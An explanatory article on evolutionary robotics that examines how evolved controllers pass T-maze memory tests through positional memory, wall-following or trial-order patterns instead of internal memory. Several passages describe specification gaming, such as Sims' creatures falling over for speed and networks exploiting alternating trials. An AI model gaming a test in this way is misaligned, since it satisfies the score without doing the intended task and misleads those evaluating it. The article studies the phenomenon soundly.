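# How evolved controllers pass tests of memory, learning and communication by unintended means

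## Evolved controllers and the tests they must pass

Evolutionary robotics produces control systems for robots by artificial selection. Researchers generate a population of random control programs, try each on a task, copy the best scorers with small random changes, and repeat the cycle for hundreds or thousands of generations. Alan Turing suggested something of this kind in the 1950s, according to Floreano and Keller's *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010). The first experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. The evolved controller is usually a small artificial neural network, which is a set of simple units, or neurons, linked by connections of varying strength. It turns the sensor readings of a robot or simulated agent into motor commands.

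The field has always had two kinds of user. *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), describes them as engineers, who want the robot to work well, and scientists, who want to understand how it works. An engineer can often stop once the robot does its job. A scientist who studies memory designs a task that seems impossible without it, evolves controllers that do the task well, and then takes the further step of concluding that they remember. Researchers have reasoned in the same way about learning and communication.

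That last step sometimes fails. Some controllers have passed such tests by storing the information in their position or by following a pattern in the order of the trials. Others have relied on neural activity left over from an earlier trial, or have signalled through a channel that nobody planned. Understanding why this can happen requires knowing what the evolutionary algorithm responds to and where an agent can store information.

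### The evolutionary algorithm

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution in a computer needs replication, variation and selection. All three are simple operations on a string of numbers. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, for example, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) evolved controllers for a simulated wheeled robot in a maze.

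They began with 20 random genotypes. A genotype is the string that the algorithm copies and alters. Here it encoded the network's connection weights and a few constants for each neuron, at 8 bits per number, and a fixed rule turned it into a working controller. Each robot then ran 16 trials, or runs of the task, of up to a minute each. Before every trial, the simulator randomly chose a new starting position, heading and corridor lengths. The score for a trial was the inverse of the robot's distance from its target at the end, and the robot's fitness was its average score over all trials. The formula that computes fitness is called the fitness function.

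Each genotype then produced one offspring, a copy in which each bit had a 2% chance of mutating. If the offspring outscored the worst parent, it replaced that parent; otherwise the algorithm discarded it. Carvalho and Nolfi halved the mutation rate after 1,000 generations, doubled the number of trials after 1,500, and ran the experiment ten times from different random starts.

Other laboratories vary the details. Many algorithms also pair genotypes and recombine them, as living things do. The route from genotype to controller can be longer too. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026) compares three routes for a simulated walking machine: a direct one, in which each number in the genotype sets one parameter of the controller, a mathematical transformation in a single step, and a developmental process with many intermediate stages. The genotype has 34 numbers and the controller 34 parameters in every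 case, and one fitness function serves all three:

$$F = 1.00D - 0.28E - 0.83I + 0.79R$$

Here *D* is the displacement the task calls for, *E* the energy used, *I* instability and *R* recovery.

### Selection depends only on the score

Every term in that formula describes something the body did, and the algorithm never checks how the network produced the behaviour. This is true even when the experimenter is interested in a mental capacity. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021), a network with 7,150 evolved weights controls an agent that must collect rewards from the arms of a maze without revisiting an arm. Its fitness is the number of rewards, plus the portion of routes completed, minus 0.2 for each repeat visit. Although the experiment is about memory, no term in this formula describes it, so two networks with the same rewards, routes and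 repeats are equally likely to reproduce, regardless of how they work internally.

Traits that the fitness function does not specify can still evolve if they raise the score. Floreano and Keller describe small round robots that evolved to drive through a looping maze without collisions. Each had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, and its wheels turned equally well both ways. The fitness function did not specify a direction of travel, but the best robots in all three populations drove with the six sensors in front, because robots that drove the other way ran into corners more often. They also drove at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly to detect a wall in time at full speed.

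Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move across land, a case that Lehman and colleagues retell. Fitness was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but got tall, rigid bodies that gained their speed by falling over. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers disagree about the edges of the category, but Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. For an evolved robot, the specification therefore includes details such as the width of a corridor or the order of the trials, as well as the fitness formula.

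The score also depends on which trials the experimenter runs. Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* analysed an agent that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used during its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. For circles, two broad regions of poor performance lay between the starting positions of the 24 trials, so a weakness there did not lower the scores of the agent's ancestors.

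### Reactive, recurrent and plastic controllers

Beer treats the nervous system, the body and the environment as coupled systems, each of which changes under the influence of the others. One set of equations in that spirit covers all the controllers discussed below. Time runs in steps, noise is left out, and body and surroundings share one symbol, $e$:

$$o_t = S(e_t) \qquad \text{(observation)}$$

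$$a_t = A(o_t, n_t, w_t) \qquad \text{(action)}$$

$$n_{t+1} = N(n_t, o_t, w_t) \qquad \text{(neural activity)}$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,H(n_t, o_t, w_t) \qquad \text{(weights)}$$

$$e_{t+1} = E(e_t, a_t) \qquad \text{(environment)}$$

The environment $e_t$ includes the agent's own position and heading, and any other agents nearby. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent's sensors detect of the environment. The activity of the neurons is $n_t$, the connection weights are $w_t$, and $\eta$ is the rate at which the weights change during the agent's life. The genotype fixes the weights or the rules by which they change, depending on the experiment.

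A reactive controller has no lasting activity and no changing weights, so the second equation reduces to $a_t = A(o_t, w)$. The same reading always produces the same action, whatever happened before. Carvalho and Nolfi's simplest robots were reactive, with sensors wired directly to motors.

In a recurrent controller, the weights stay constant, but activity at one step affects activity at the next. This can happen through connections that loop back or through neurons that respond slowly. The continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which is common in this field, has both.

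A controller is plastic if $\eta$ is above zero, and the change in its weights is called synaptic plasticity. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano's plastic networks started each life with small random weights. Their 60-bit genotype encoded the sign of each neuron's outgoing connections, a learning rate, and a choice among four learning rules, but no weights. The simplest rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. For comparison, Blynel and Floreano also evolved CTRNNs with a 325-bit genotype that encoded the weights, which then stayed fixed.

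Blynel and Floreano point out that a network's output depends on activity multiplied by weight, so a slow change in either can, to a first approximation, have the same effect. An agent whose behaviour improves with experience may therefore have changed its weights or only its activity. This is a reason not to equate recurrence with memory and plasticity with learning.

### Four places for information

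An agent's action at any moment depends on its current observation, activity and weights, passed through functions that the genotype has fixed. If the agent acts as though it knew something about the past, the information must have reached it through one of these.

Experimenters usually think of information as being held in a controller's weights and neural activity, but the environment can hold it too. An action changes $e$, and $e$ determines the next observation, so even a reactive controller can act now in a way that alters what it senses later. Information held in the surroundings, or in the agent's position relative to them, is external memory, and Carvalho and Nolfi call its use cognitive offloading. Their everyday example is a person who crosses two fingers as a reminder; in robotics, they cite agents that drop markers to find the way home. Nolfi (2002) had already shown in *Power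 and Limits of Reactive Agents* that agents with no internal state can solve relatively complex tasks. He also argued that many cases lie between the purely reactive and the purely internal. For instance, an agent may store only its own recent actions, and that record can indirectly encode something about the world.

The genotype is the remaining place to store information. It cannot record what happens during a controller's life, but if every life follows the same schedule of trials, selection will favour genotypes that suit the schedule. When food lies on the left in 70 trials out of 100, a controller that always turns left scores 70% without sensors. Lehman and colleagues report a subtler case, a learning experiment in which edible and poisonous items strictly alternated. The evolved networks followed the alternation and ignored the items.

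### What a trial boundary resets

An agent's life often contains many trials, and the experimenter's program resets some variables between them. The experimenter chooses which variables to reset, and any that are not reset can carry information from one trial into the next.

Blynel and Floreano tested whether a robot could find out which end of a track held a reward area and then keep returning to it. The area stayed at one end for the first three of six trials and at the other end for the last three. At the start of each trial, the program placed the robot at random in the middle third of the track, so its position could not carry information over from the previous trial. The program reset activity (in the CTRNNs) and weights (in the plastic networks) to their starting values only once every six trials, which suited this task because the robot was supposed to carry knowledge from trial to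 trial.

In an experiment on synaptic plasticity that uses the same program, improvement would not prove plasticity, because a recurrent network could carry activity over from the previous trial and improve without changing its weights. If the program clears the network's activity but starts the robot where it last stopped, the robot's position carries the information over instead.

Resetting a controller between trials cannot remove what selection has built into its genotype. Only an unpredictable schedule keeps that from being useful. Blynel and Floreano's schedule was partly predictable, because the end rewarded first was random but the reward always switched ends after the third trial. In principle, a controller could have evolved to change ends on the fourth trial unprompted. Instead, the typical robot they describe went to the old end first and turned round when the reward signal stayed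 off.

### From passing to mechanism

A hypothetical agent starts each trial in a short corridor with two doors at the far end. A lamp lights up on the left or right wall, then goes dark. The agent rolls on and scores a point if it leaves by the door on the lamp's side. This is a delayed-response task, because the right action depends on a cue that is no longer visible. Over 100 trials, with a fair coin deciding the lamp's side, an agent that guessed would score about 50. This agent scores 98, which passes the test, so it remembers which side the lamp was on.

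Only a weaker conclusion follows from the equations. The lamp is off when the agent chooses, so if the agent goes left after a left lamp and right after a right lamp, its observation, its activity or its weights must differ between the two kinds of trial at that moment. The experimenter meant the test to require a difference in activity. But the agent may have steered towards the lamp while it was lit and then rolled along the wall on that side. It could then distinguish the two kinds of trial by the nearby wall, and a reactive controller would be enough. A plastic network could also have changed a weight while the lamp was on.

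Suppose the experimenter had, for convenience, alternated the lamp between left and right. A controller could then ignore the lamp. If it changed doors after a success and kept the same door after a failure, it would choose wrongly at most once in 100 trials, on the first. This rule requires some trace of the last door and the last result, so it works only if that trace survives from one trial to the next.

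Small changes turn the same corridor into a test of learning or communication. To test learning, the food is placed behind the door on the lamp's side in some lives and behind the opposite door in others, and the agent has ten trials to find out which. Success may count as learning in a behavioural sense, but it does not by itself show that any weight changed. To test communication, a second agent is added that can see the lamp and flash a signal to the first. If the first agent then chooses the right door, it may be responding to the flashes, but it may also be responding to where the second agent stands, because that agent is part of its environment and its position may give the answer away just as well.

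Inferring from a pass that a controller remembers, learns or communicates is therefore an argument by elimination, and it holds only if the controller could not have passed in any other way. A pass is still some evidence if the alternatives are merely unlikely, but that is a poor assumption to make about evolution. As Carvalho and Nolfi note, adaptation tends to find the simpler solution first, and a reactive solution typically needs less machinery than one with internal states. When a simpler solution can pass the test, the intended mechanism is often the less likely explanation of a high score.

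Published descriptions do not always distinguish how well a controller scored from how it achieved that score. Meyer and colleagues report that Nick Jakobi evolved recurrent networks that let a small robot "memorize" on which side of a corridor it had passed through a beam of light, so that it could turn to that side at a T-junction. The networks had the connections that such a memory would need, and the description may well be right. But a correct turn does not prove that the robot used memory, because a robot can solve a maze of this design without any internal memory, as Carvalho and Nolfi point out.

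## Using position as memory in a simple maze

### The road sign task

In the road sign task, a robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and drives along a corridor, passing a light on its left or right. Some distance after the light drops out of view, the robot reaches a junction and must turn to the side where the light was. *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism* (Ziemke and Thieme, 2002) explains that this is a simple delayed-response task, a kind that experimental psychologists routinely use to study short-term memory.

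In monkeys and people, neurons in several brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex, stay active between the cue and the response. Most robot studies of the task used recurrent networks on a similar assumption, that the light would set off a pattern of activity that lasted through the delay and served in place of the light when the robot reached the junction.

The task seems to test memory because the light is out of view at the junction, so the robot's sensors give the same readings whichever side the light was on. A reactive controller would turn the same way every time and be right half the time. Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, call this problem aliasing, where an agent gets the same stimulus in situations that require different actions.

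The maze is still in use, and AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a version of it as a prototypical task for agents that learn from reward. The agent sees red or green as it enters and must move up or down accordingly at the far end. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning fail because they are designed for problems in which the best possible agent responds only to what it currently observes.

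But the argument holds only if the robot reaches the junction in the same place and facing the same way, whether the light was on the left or the right. An agent in a grid-world corridor one square wide must do so, but a wheeled robot in a corridor several times its own width can arrive on the left or right side.

### Following the wall

The reactive solution uses that freedom, as the agent in the corridor with two doors could. The robot steers towards the light while it is visible and then keeps to the wall on that side. At the junction, following the wall round the corner takes the robot into the correct arm.

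Carvalho and Nolfi credit the demonstration to Ziemke and Thieme, who had evolved a network that could change its own connection weights during a run but never did so in the basic maze. If the light was on the left, the robot followed the left wall to the goal. If it was on the right, the robot drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction, then turned right.

Ziemke and Thieme randomised the robot's starting position and heading and the light's position to rule out brittle solutions. This solution still worked, because a robot that steers by the light and the walls can correct for such differences as it goes. They also presented the situations in a fixed cycle, so left and right lights alternated. A controller with some memory might have exploited this, but this one cannot have done so, because its weights never changed.

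They cite similar reactive solutions reported earlier by two colleagues at the University of Skövde, Bergfeldt and Linaker (2002), in *Self-organized modulation of a neural robot controller*. That paper's layered system had an upper level that could adjust a reactive lower level when needed. Some later work also cites a 1997 paper by Nick Jakobi on this point, but Jakobi mentioned storage outside the controller only as an unlikely possibility.

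### When the stored bit survives

How well position works as memory depends on what the robot does after the light has gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round robot 6 cm across is in a corridor 20 cm wide. Its centre can then be up to 7 cm either side of the midline. Let $y$ be the centre's distance to the left of the midline in centimetres, with negative values on the right.

The robot starts within 3 cm of the midline, and a left light makes it steer 6 cm to the left, so it leaves the lit stretch with $y$ at 3 cm or more. A right light does the reverse. From then on, the sign of $y$ is the stored bit, and the robot reads it at the junction by turning towards the nearer wall.

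In the dark stretch, the position changes from step to step like this:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + k\,(c - y_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is the position the robot steers towards, $k$ is the fraction of the distance to $c$ that it closes in one step, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random sideways slip with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. Three reactive controllers differ only in $c$ and $k$. The first drives straight ahead without correcting for slips ($k = 0$). The second avoids both walls by steering to the middle ($c = 0$, $k = 0.2$). The third follows the nearer wall ($k = 0.2$, with $c = 5$ on the left half of the corridor and $c = -5$ on the right half).

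The table gives the chance that a robot is on the wrong side of the midline after a given number of steps if it left the light at $y = 3$, the least favourable case.

| Behaviour in the dark stretch | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight ahead | 0.1% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Steers to the middle | 26% | 49% | 50% |
| Follows the nearer wall | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

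For the robot that drives straight, the slips add up, and their spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. It reaches 1.5 cm after 25 steps and 3 cm after 100, so a longer corridor makes the memory less reliable. The robot that steers to the middle stays clear of both walls, but its steering erases the bit. Ten corrections shrink the original 3 cm offset to 0.3 cm, less than the 0.5 cm of scatter from the slips, so the robot has to guess.

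The same kind of correction protects the bit in the wall follower. It holds the robot about 5 cm from the midline with a scatter of 0.5 cm, so the midline is ten standard deviations away and the length of the corridor hardly matters. Each wall-following path has a basin of attraction, the set of positions and headings from which the robot converges on that path. Carvalho and Nolfi use basins of attraction to explain why small disturbances seldom changed where their robots ended up in a larger maze with two junctions.

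The wall follower can still fail in two ways. If the light moves the robot 2 cm instead of 6, a robot that started more than 2 cm to the wrong side never crosses the midline. With starting positions spread evenly, this happens in one trial out of six, and the robot then follows the wall on the wrong side. A single shove of more than 5 cm across the corridor has the same effect. The controller has no record of the light other than the robot's position, so it cannot correct the error.

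### Was Jakobi's robot remembering?

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) chose the T-maze because he wanted a behaviour at least one step up from the simple reactive ones then common in the field. He wrote that a successful controller must depend on "some internal or (less likely in this case) external state".

He evolved recurrent networks, usually of ten neurons, in a simulation. In each trial, a network earned points for distance travelled, plus a bonus of 100 for the correct turn. He then loaded one network into a real Khepera, a round robot 5.8 cm across, and ran it 20 times in each of three corridors, 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way in all 60 runs.

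Jakobi did not test which kind of state the network relied on, but his set-up makes wall-following an unlikely explanation. To save computing time, he did not simulate the junction. When the virtual robot had gone far enough along the first corridor, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This erased its distance from the walls of the first corridor, so a controller that stored the bit only in that distance could not have earned the bonus reliably.

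Heading is harder to exclude. A robot that pointed slightly left before the rotation would presumably have pointed slightly left after it, and a reactive controller could have used that angle. In the wider real corridors, however, the robot sometimes had to turn more than 90 degrees to enter the correct arm, which means it had reached the junction pointing somewhat away from that arm. A controller that simply continued in the direction it was already angled would have gone the wrong way. Jakobi's guess about internal state was probably right, though the 60 correct turns alone would not have shown it.

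### Counting the internal states

In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim made a simulated Khepera robot drive straight ahead until it reached the junction, so that it could not use its position as memory. Kim could then measure how much internal memory the task needs.

Kim used finite state machines instead of neural networks. Each machine is always in one of a few states, and a table gives its next state and motor command for each sensor reading. The number of states is therefore an exact measure of memory. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded both correct turns and small machines, and Kim repeated each experiment 25 times.

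With one light, single-state machines, which are purely reactive, chose correctly half the time. Two states were enough for a perfect score. In one such machine, the first state meant "turn right", and a light on the left switched it to a second state that meant "turn left".

With two lights in the corridor, the number depended on the rule:

- When the light nearer the junction gave the direction, two states were enough, because each new light could overwrite the last.
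- When the light nearer the start gave the direction, the machine needed three, since it had to distinguish "no light yet" from "left" and "right" in order to ignore the second light.
- When the robot had to turn left if both lights were on the same side and right if they were on opposite sides, it needed four.

These numbers depend on the robot as well as the maze. Kim notes that the one-light task becomes purely reactive if the robot can move freely in the corridor, so the same maze requires two internal states if the robot can't steer and only one if it can.

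Internal memory has its own trouble with noise. Kim's machines reduced each light sensor to on or off by comparing its reading with a threshold, and near the threshold noise could flip the result back and forth. Suppose the true reading changes by $\delta$ per step and the noise is spread evenly between $-L$ and $L$. Kim's estimate of the chance of a flip from one step to the next is then

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2L}\right)^2$$

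for $\delta$ up to $2L$, and zero beyond that. With $\delta$ equal to $L$, the chance is 12.5%. If the robot drives at half the speed, $\delta$ halves and the chance rises to 28%.

Kim describes three machines that evolved without noise and never made an error without it. When Kim added noise, the machines with two and four states still made no errors, but the performance of the one with three states fell to 88%, because a flickering reading could trigger a change of state that had never occurred during its evolution.

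Kim then let evolution set a separate threshold for each state. A machine could now register a weak light at first and then require a much stronger one before changing state again. With this change, the hardest task required three states instead of four, even with high noise. Like the wall follower, these machines kept a gap between the two stored values that noise rarely crossed.

### A network that switches between reactions

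Robots that can both steer and store information internally might use either method. Ziemke and Thieme's experiments show which method evolved in six mazes of increasing difficulty.

Their controller has two parts. One connects the sensors directly to the motors through a set of weights $w$, and also drives two state units with activity $s$. The other can replace all of those weights at once, but only when a decision unit $d$ is active enough:

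$$w_{t+1} = \begin{cases} V s_t & \text{if } d_t \ge 0.5 \\ w_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The matrix $V$ comes from the genotype and stays fixed for life. While the decision unit is quiet, the robot is reactive. When the unit fires, the robot acquires a different set of reactions, which last until the unit fires again. The memory is stored in the weights, so no activity has to continue through the delay.

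Ziemke and Thieme evolved this controller separately for each maze, over 1,000 generations, in a simulated Khepera robot with noisy sensors and motors. A run ended when the robot touched a wall or entered a wrong arm, and its fitness was the number of situations it had solved by then, up to 20. For every maze, some evolved controllers reached the goal reliably, and Ziemke and Thieme analysed a representative one.

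| Maze | Correct turns | When the network changed its weights |
|---|---|---|
| One light, one junction | Towards the light | Never |
| One light, one junction | Away from the light | After a right light |
| A light before each junction | Towards each light | After a left light |
| A light before each junction | Towards the first, away from the second | When the first light was on the right, up to three times |
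| Two lights before the first junction | Towards each light, in order | After a left light |
| Two lights before the first junction | Towards the first, away from the second | Once in every situation |

In most of these mazes, the network had a default reaction, often following one wall, that solved some of the situations. It changed its weights only where this default would have failed.

A controller's use of memory does not prove that the task requires it. The network used internal memory in the second maze, but nothing suggests that the maze required it. In principle, a robot could solve it without memory by steering away from the light and following the opposite wall, the mirror image of the basic reactive solution.

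In the fifth maze, the network's weights recorded that there had been a left light, and the robot's path recorded whether it was the first or second of the two lights. A left light made the network switch to weights that turned the robot slightly to the right, so it crossed the corridor diagonally. If the left light came first, the robot began the diagonal earlier and met the far wall of the junction at a different angle. It then turned according to which of its front sensors responded.

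In the last maze, the link between light and memory was even less direct. In three of the four situations, something other than a light triggered the change of weights. For example, when the first light was on the left, the robot circled to the right, away from the junction, until it faced a wall, and sensing the wall triggered the change. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the new weights match the behaviour the robot needs next and can hardly count as a representation of the light. An experimenter who searched this network for a stored copy of "left" or "right" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had no memory.

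### Richer states and richer stimuli

Pezzulo and Nolfi divide methods for handling aliasing into two families, which they call cognitive enrichment and sensorimotor enrichment. In cognitive enrichment, the agent adds to its internal state so that this state differs between two situations with the same stimulus. In sensorimotor enrichment, the agent acts so that its next stimulus will differ, and then it needs no internal record. In the earlier notation, cognitive enrichment makes $n_t$ or $w_t$ differ between the two situations, and sensorimotor enrichment makes $o_t$ differ.

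One example of cognitive enrichment is an agent that starts in the dark in one of two mazes, blue or cyan, with the reward in a different arm in each. It updates a probability for each maze with every observation. At first it detours to a lit spot to see the maze's colour before going for the reward. After 18 trials, it is certain of the colour and skips the detour.

Both families act to gain information, one by making a detour and the other by steering towards a wall that will later indicate the correct turn. An observer therefore cannot tell them apart by asking whether the robot moved in an informative way. They differ in where the information is stored afterwards. The first agent stores the colour internally, so it would still have it if someone put it back at the start after the detour. The wall follower stores the information in its position, so it would turn the wrong way if someone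 moved it to the other wall.

Pezzulo and Nolfi also claim that evolved or trained agents exploit sensorimotor enrichment in all experiments that leave them free to find their own solution, because selection favours whatever is simple and effective. They add that a combination of the two methods probably works best in most cases. Ziemke and Thieme's robots fit this second claim better than they fit a general preference for simplicity. The robots used walls and corners in every maze, but in the second maze the network changed its weights even though a simpler reactive solution was probably available.

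### Leaving markers

An agent can also store information by changing its surroundings instead of its position. In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route Toward Memory*, Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways to give a neural network memory: recurrent connections, delayed copies of earlier inputs, or control of an agent that drops markers and detects them later. The marker-dropping network is purely feed-forward, so it can get information about the past only through its sensors. As the title indicates, they see markers as an easier route to memory for evolution to find.

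In the road sign maze, if a marker beside the light was out of range at the junction, a reactive agent could still lay a trail by following the rule "if there is a light or a marker on the left, drop another marker on the left". Each marker would trigger the next, and the trail would reach the junction even if the robot drifted across the corridor on the way. Unless the experimenter's program removed the markers after each trial, the next robot would find a trail indicating the previous trial's answer.

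Agents can also learn such habits within a single lifetime. *The origin of epistemic structures* presents a simulation in which organisms with only reactive behaviour learn to add markers to their world systematically, which reduces their cognitive load. The paper's real-world examples include pheromone trails and colour codes.

An agent can use markers as memory only if its designer has given it something to drop and a sensor to detect it, so their use is unlikely to come as a surprise. Any robot that can steer can use its position as memory without extra equipment. To prevent this, an experimenter has to restrict the robot's movement, as Kim did, or discard its position partway through the trial, as Jakobi's simulation did.

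*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) formalises the general idea mathematically, proving that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, learning agents that could see paths through space needed less memory to perform well. Martin (2026), presenting this work at a symposium, added that an agent can externalise memory without intending to. The wall-following robot is a simple case. It steers towards a light and then along a wall, and nothing in its controller marks either action as storing information.

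## The double T-maze experiments, with and without positional memory

Wall-following can solve the simple T-maze completely, so internal memory gives no advantage there. Carvalho and Nolfi asked what happens when this method works only part of the time. In their maze, which has two lights and two junctions, robots can still use their own position and heading as external memory (positional memory), but the best purely reactive robot succeeded in only 71.7% of trials. A partial solution like this might lead to the evolution of internal memory, or evolution might stop there.

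### The claim that reactive solutions are a trap

Two papers that Carvalho and Nolfi cite gave reasons to expect evolution to stop. Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012), in *With a little help from selection pressures*, proposed that a fitness function can reward success in a memory task without rewarding the steps that lead to memory. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, extended the argument to learning and communication. Both papers call this problem deception, because selecting for higher scores leads the population to behaviour that has little to do with the solution.

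An internal memory for the simple T-maze needs several parts. The light has to change the activity of some neuron, the change has to last through the dark stretch, and the neuron has to affect the motors at the junction without disturbing the robot before it gets there. One part without the others doesn't raise the score, and a neuron that affects the motors too early may lower it by steering the robot into a wall. A controller that ignores the light and always turns left scores 50%. If its descendants fill the population, a mutant with half a memory has no advantage over them. The population is then at a local optimum, where no small change raises the score, although a very different controller would score higher.

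The two papers propose different remedies. Ollion and colleagues added a second objective that rewards a controller for having a memory, however the controller stores it. Multi-objective algorithms usually keep a controller unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on one, so a robot with a memory it cannot yet use may survive. Lehman and Miikkulainen used novelty search, which ignores the score and selects agents whose behaviour differs from what the algorithm has already seen. They tested it on three versions of a T-maze, designed to require communication, memory and learning respectively. Selection for fitness often converged on simple behaviours that lacked the required ability, while novelty search often evolved it.

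A robot that always turns away from the light shows why this might work. It scores zero, so selection for fitness discards it. But it retains information about which side the light was on, and would score perfectly if it reversed its response at the junction. Novelty search would keep it, at least while few other robots behaved the same way.

Carvalho and Nolfi accepted that partial solutions can trap evolution, but they expected a partial solution to help if small changes could turn it into a better one without lowering the score along the way.

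### Two lights and two junctions

The robot starts in a central corridor about 4.5 metres long, with one green light in the first part and another in the second, each on the left or the right. The side of the first light indicates the correct turn at the first junction, and the side of the second indicates the correct turn at the next. The four combinations of lights correspond to four destinations. A blue cylinder stands at the correct destination, and a trial ends as soon as the robot takes a wrong turn.

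The simulated robot is 17 cm across. Its network has 22 sensory neurons, which receive readings from infrared sensors, a rotating scanner and a camera, and two motor neurons, one for each wheel. Carvalho and Nolfi added noise to the readings and compared three versions of the network:

- In the reactive version, the sensory neurons connect directly to the motor neurons.
- The continuous version adds six internal neurons whose activity depends partly on their own previous activity.
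- In the recurrent version, those six neurons also connect to one another.

A common equation for a continuous neuron is

$$h_t = \tau h_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\sigma(u_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the neuron's activity, $u_t$ its total input, $\sigma$ a function that keeps the result within bounds, and $\tau$ a time constant between 0 and 1. The network updates every 50 milliseconds. If $\tau$ is 0.95, the trace of a past input halves in about 0.7 seconds, and if $\tau$ is 0.99, it halves in about three and a half seconds. Such a neuron can retain a light for a while, but the trace fades. Connections among the neurons can make a trace last longer, because the neurons can keep one another active.

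Carvalho and Nolfi ran evolution ten times with each version and tested the best robot from the last generation of each run in 600 trials. The best reactive robot succeeded in 71.7% of trials, the best continuous robot in 92.8% and the best recurrent robot in 96.3%. A robot that always went to the same destination would succeed in 25%.

Those three percentages describe individual robots. Across the ten runs of each version, scores did not differ significantly between versions, and only a minority of runs came close to a perfect score. Internal neurons made a very high score possible, but they did not reliably improve a typical run.

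Carvalho and Nolfi found no significant difference between the best continuous and the best recurrent robot (p = 0.308), but this p-value doesn't match the robots' scores. With 600 trials for each robot, 92.8% and 96.3% give a p-value of about 0.01, so the recurrent robot was probably a little better. This hardly affects the comparison between versions, since the test concerns only one robot of each.

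### Four basins of attraction

A reactive robot that reaches four destinations with no internal record of the lights needs some explanation. In the notation used earlier, putting a reactive controller's action into the equation for the environment leaves a single rule:

$$e_{t+1} = E\big(e_t,\,A(S(e_t),w)\big) = F(e_t)$$

Once the lights are out of view, the only things that vary in $e$ during a trial are the robot's two coordinates and its heading. If there is no noise, these three numbers determine the rest of its path. A fixed-point attractor is a state in which the system stays once it gets there, and to which it returns from nearby states. Carvalho and Nolfi found four of them, one for each destination. The basin of attraction of destination $k$ is then

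$$B_k = \{\,e : F^{m}(e) \to k \ \text{ as } m \text{ increases}\,\}$$

Here $F^m$ means applying $F$ $m$ times. The robot's reactions never have to change. If it is in the correct basin when it leaves the lights behind, its ordinary responses to the walls guide it the rest of the way.

In a trial where the first light is on the right and the second is on the left, the best reactive robot moves right at the first light and back to the left at the second, so it is roughly midway between the walls when it reaches the end of the corridor. It turns right at the first junction, and because it started the turn from that position, it ends up on the left side of the second corridor. It then turns left at the second junction.

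If both lights are on the right, the robot reaches the end of the first corridor on the far right. It again turns right, because there is a wall ahead and the right wall is nearer than the left. But this turn has a different shape and leaves the robot on the right side of the second corridor, so it turns right again at the next junction. Its position before the first junction therefore determines both the direction and the path of the first turn, and that path determines the second turn.

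The robot usually recovers from small slips, as a wall follower does in the simple maze. The robot's heading separates basins that can seem to overlap on a map of the maze.

Noise can push the robot across the border between neighbouring paths where they diverge only weakly. The best reactive robot had most trouble when the first light was on the left and the second on the right. In 10.7% of these trials, it failed to take up the correct position as it passed the lights and went to the right-left destination. In another 46.7%, it made the first turn correctly but then drifted into the left-left basin. It therefore reached the correct destination in at most 43% of these trials.

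### Where the robots stored the lights

To check that the robot's position determined its destination, Carvalho and Nolfi placed the best reactive robot at the end of the first corridor, up to 40 cm either side of the midline and turned by up to 55 degrees. Its destination depended mainly on its position and less on its heading. They also trained a small neural network to predict the destination from the robot's position and heading 40 cm before the first junction. The predictions were 84% accurate, and they attribute the errors to noise in the robot's sensors and motors.

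A good prediction is weaker evidence when the robot also has internal neurons, because its position and neural activity might both depend on the lights. Carvalho and Nolfi therefore moved the best robots of all three versions from one basin to another partway through a trial. They did this at four points in the maze, over 2,400 trials, and sometimes held the robot still for one or three seconds after moving it. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot still reached its original destination.

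| Best robot | Without displacement | Free to move at once | Held for 1 second | Held for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 71.7% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Continuous | 92.8% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Recurrent | 96.3% | 60% | 20% | None |

The reactive and continuous robots went to the destination that matched their new position in 98% of cases. This is surprising for the continuous robot, which had six neurons that could store past input and scored 21 percentage points higher than the reactive robot, yet did not use those neurons to remember the lights.

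The robot with internal neurons seems to have used them mainly to steer better. One metre before the lights, the variance of its sideways position was about a third of the reactive robot's. Because it lined itself up first, the same response to a light was more likely to put it in the correct basin. It also kept the paths to different destinations further apart. An experimenter who removed the internal neurons and saw the score fall could easily conclude that they had stored a memory of the lights.

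The recurrent robot lined itself up in the same way, but it also had an internal record. After a displacement, it returned to its original basin 60% of the time and went to a wrong destination the other 40%. Its recovery rate fell quickly when Carvalho and Nolfi held it still. The internal record may have faded, or readings from the new position may have overwritten it. The record was a short-lived backup for the robot's positional memory and could not have replaced that memory for a whole trial.

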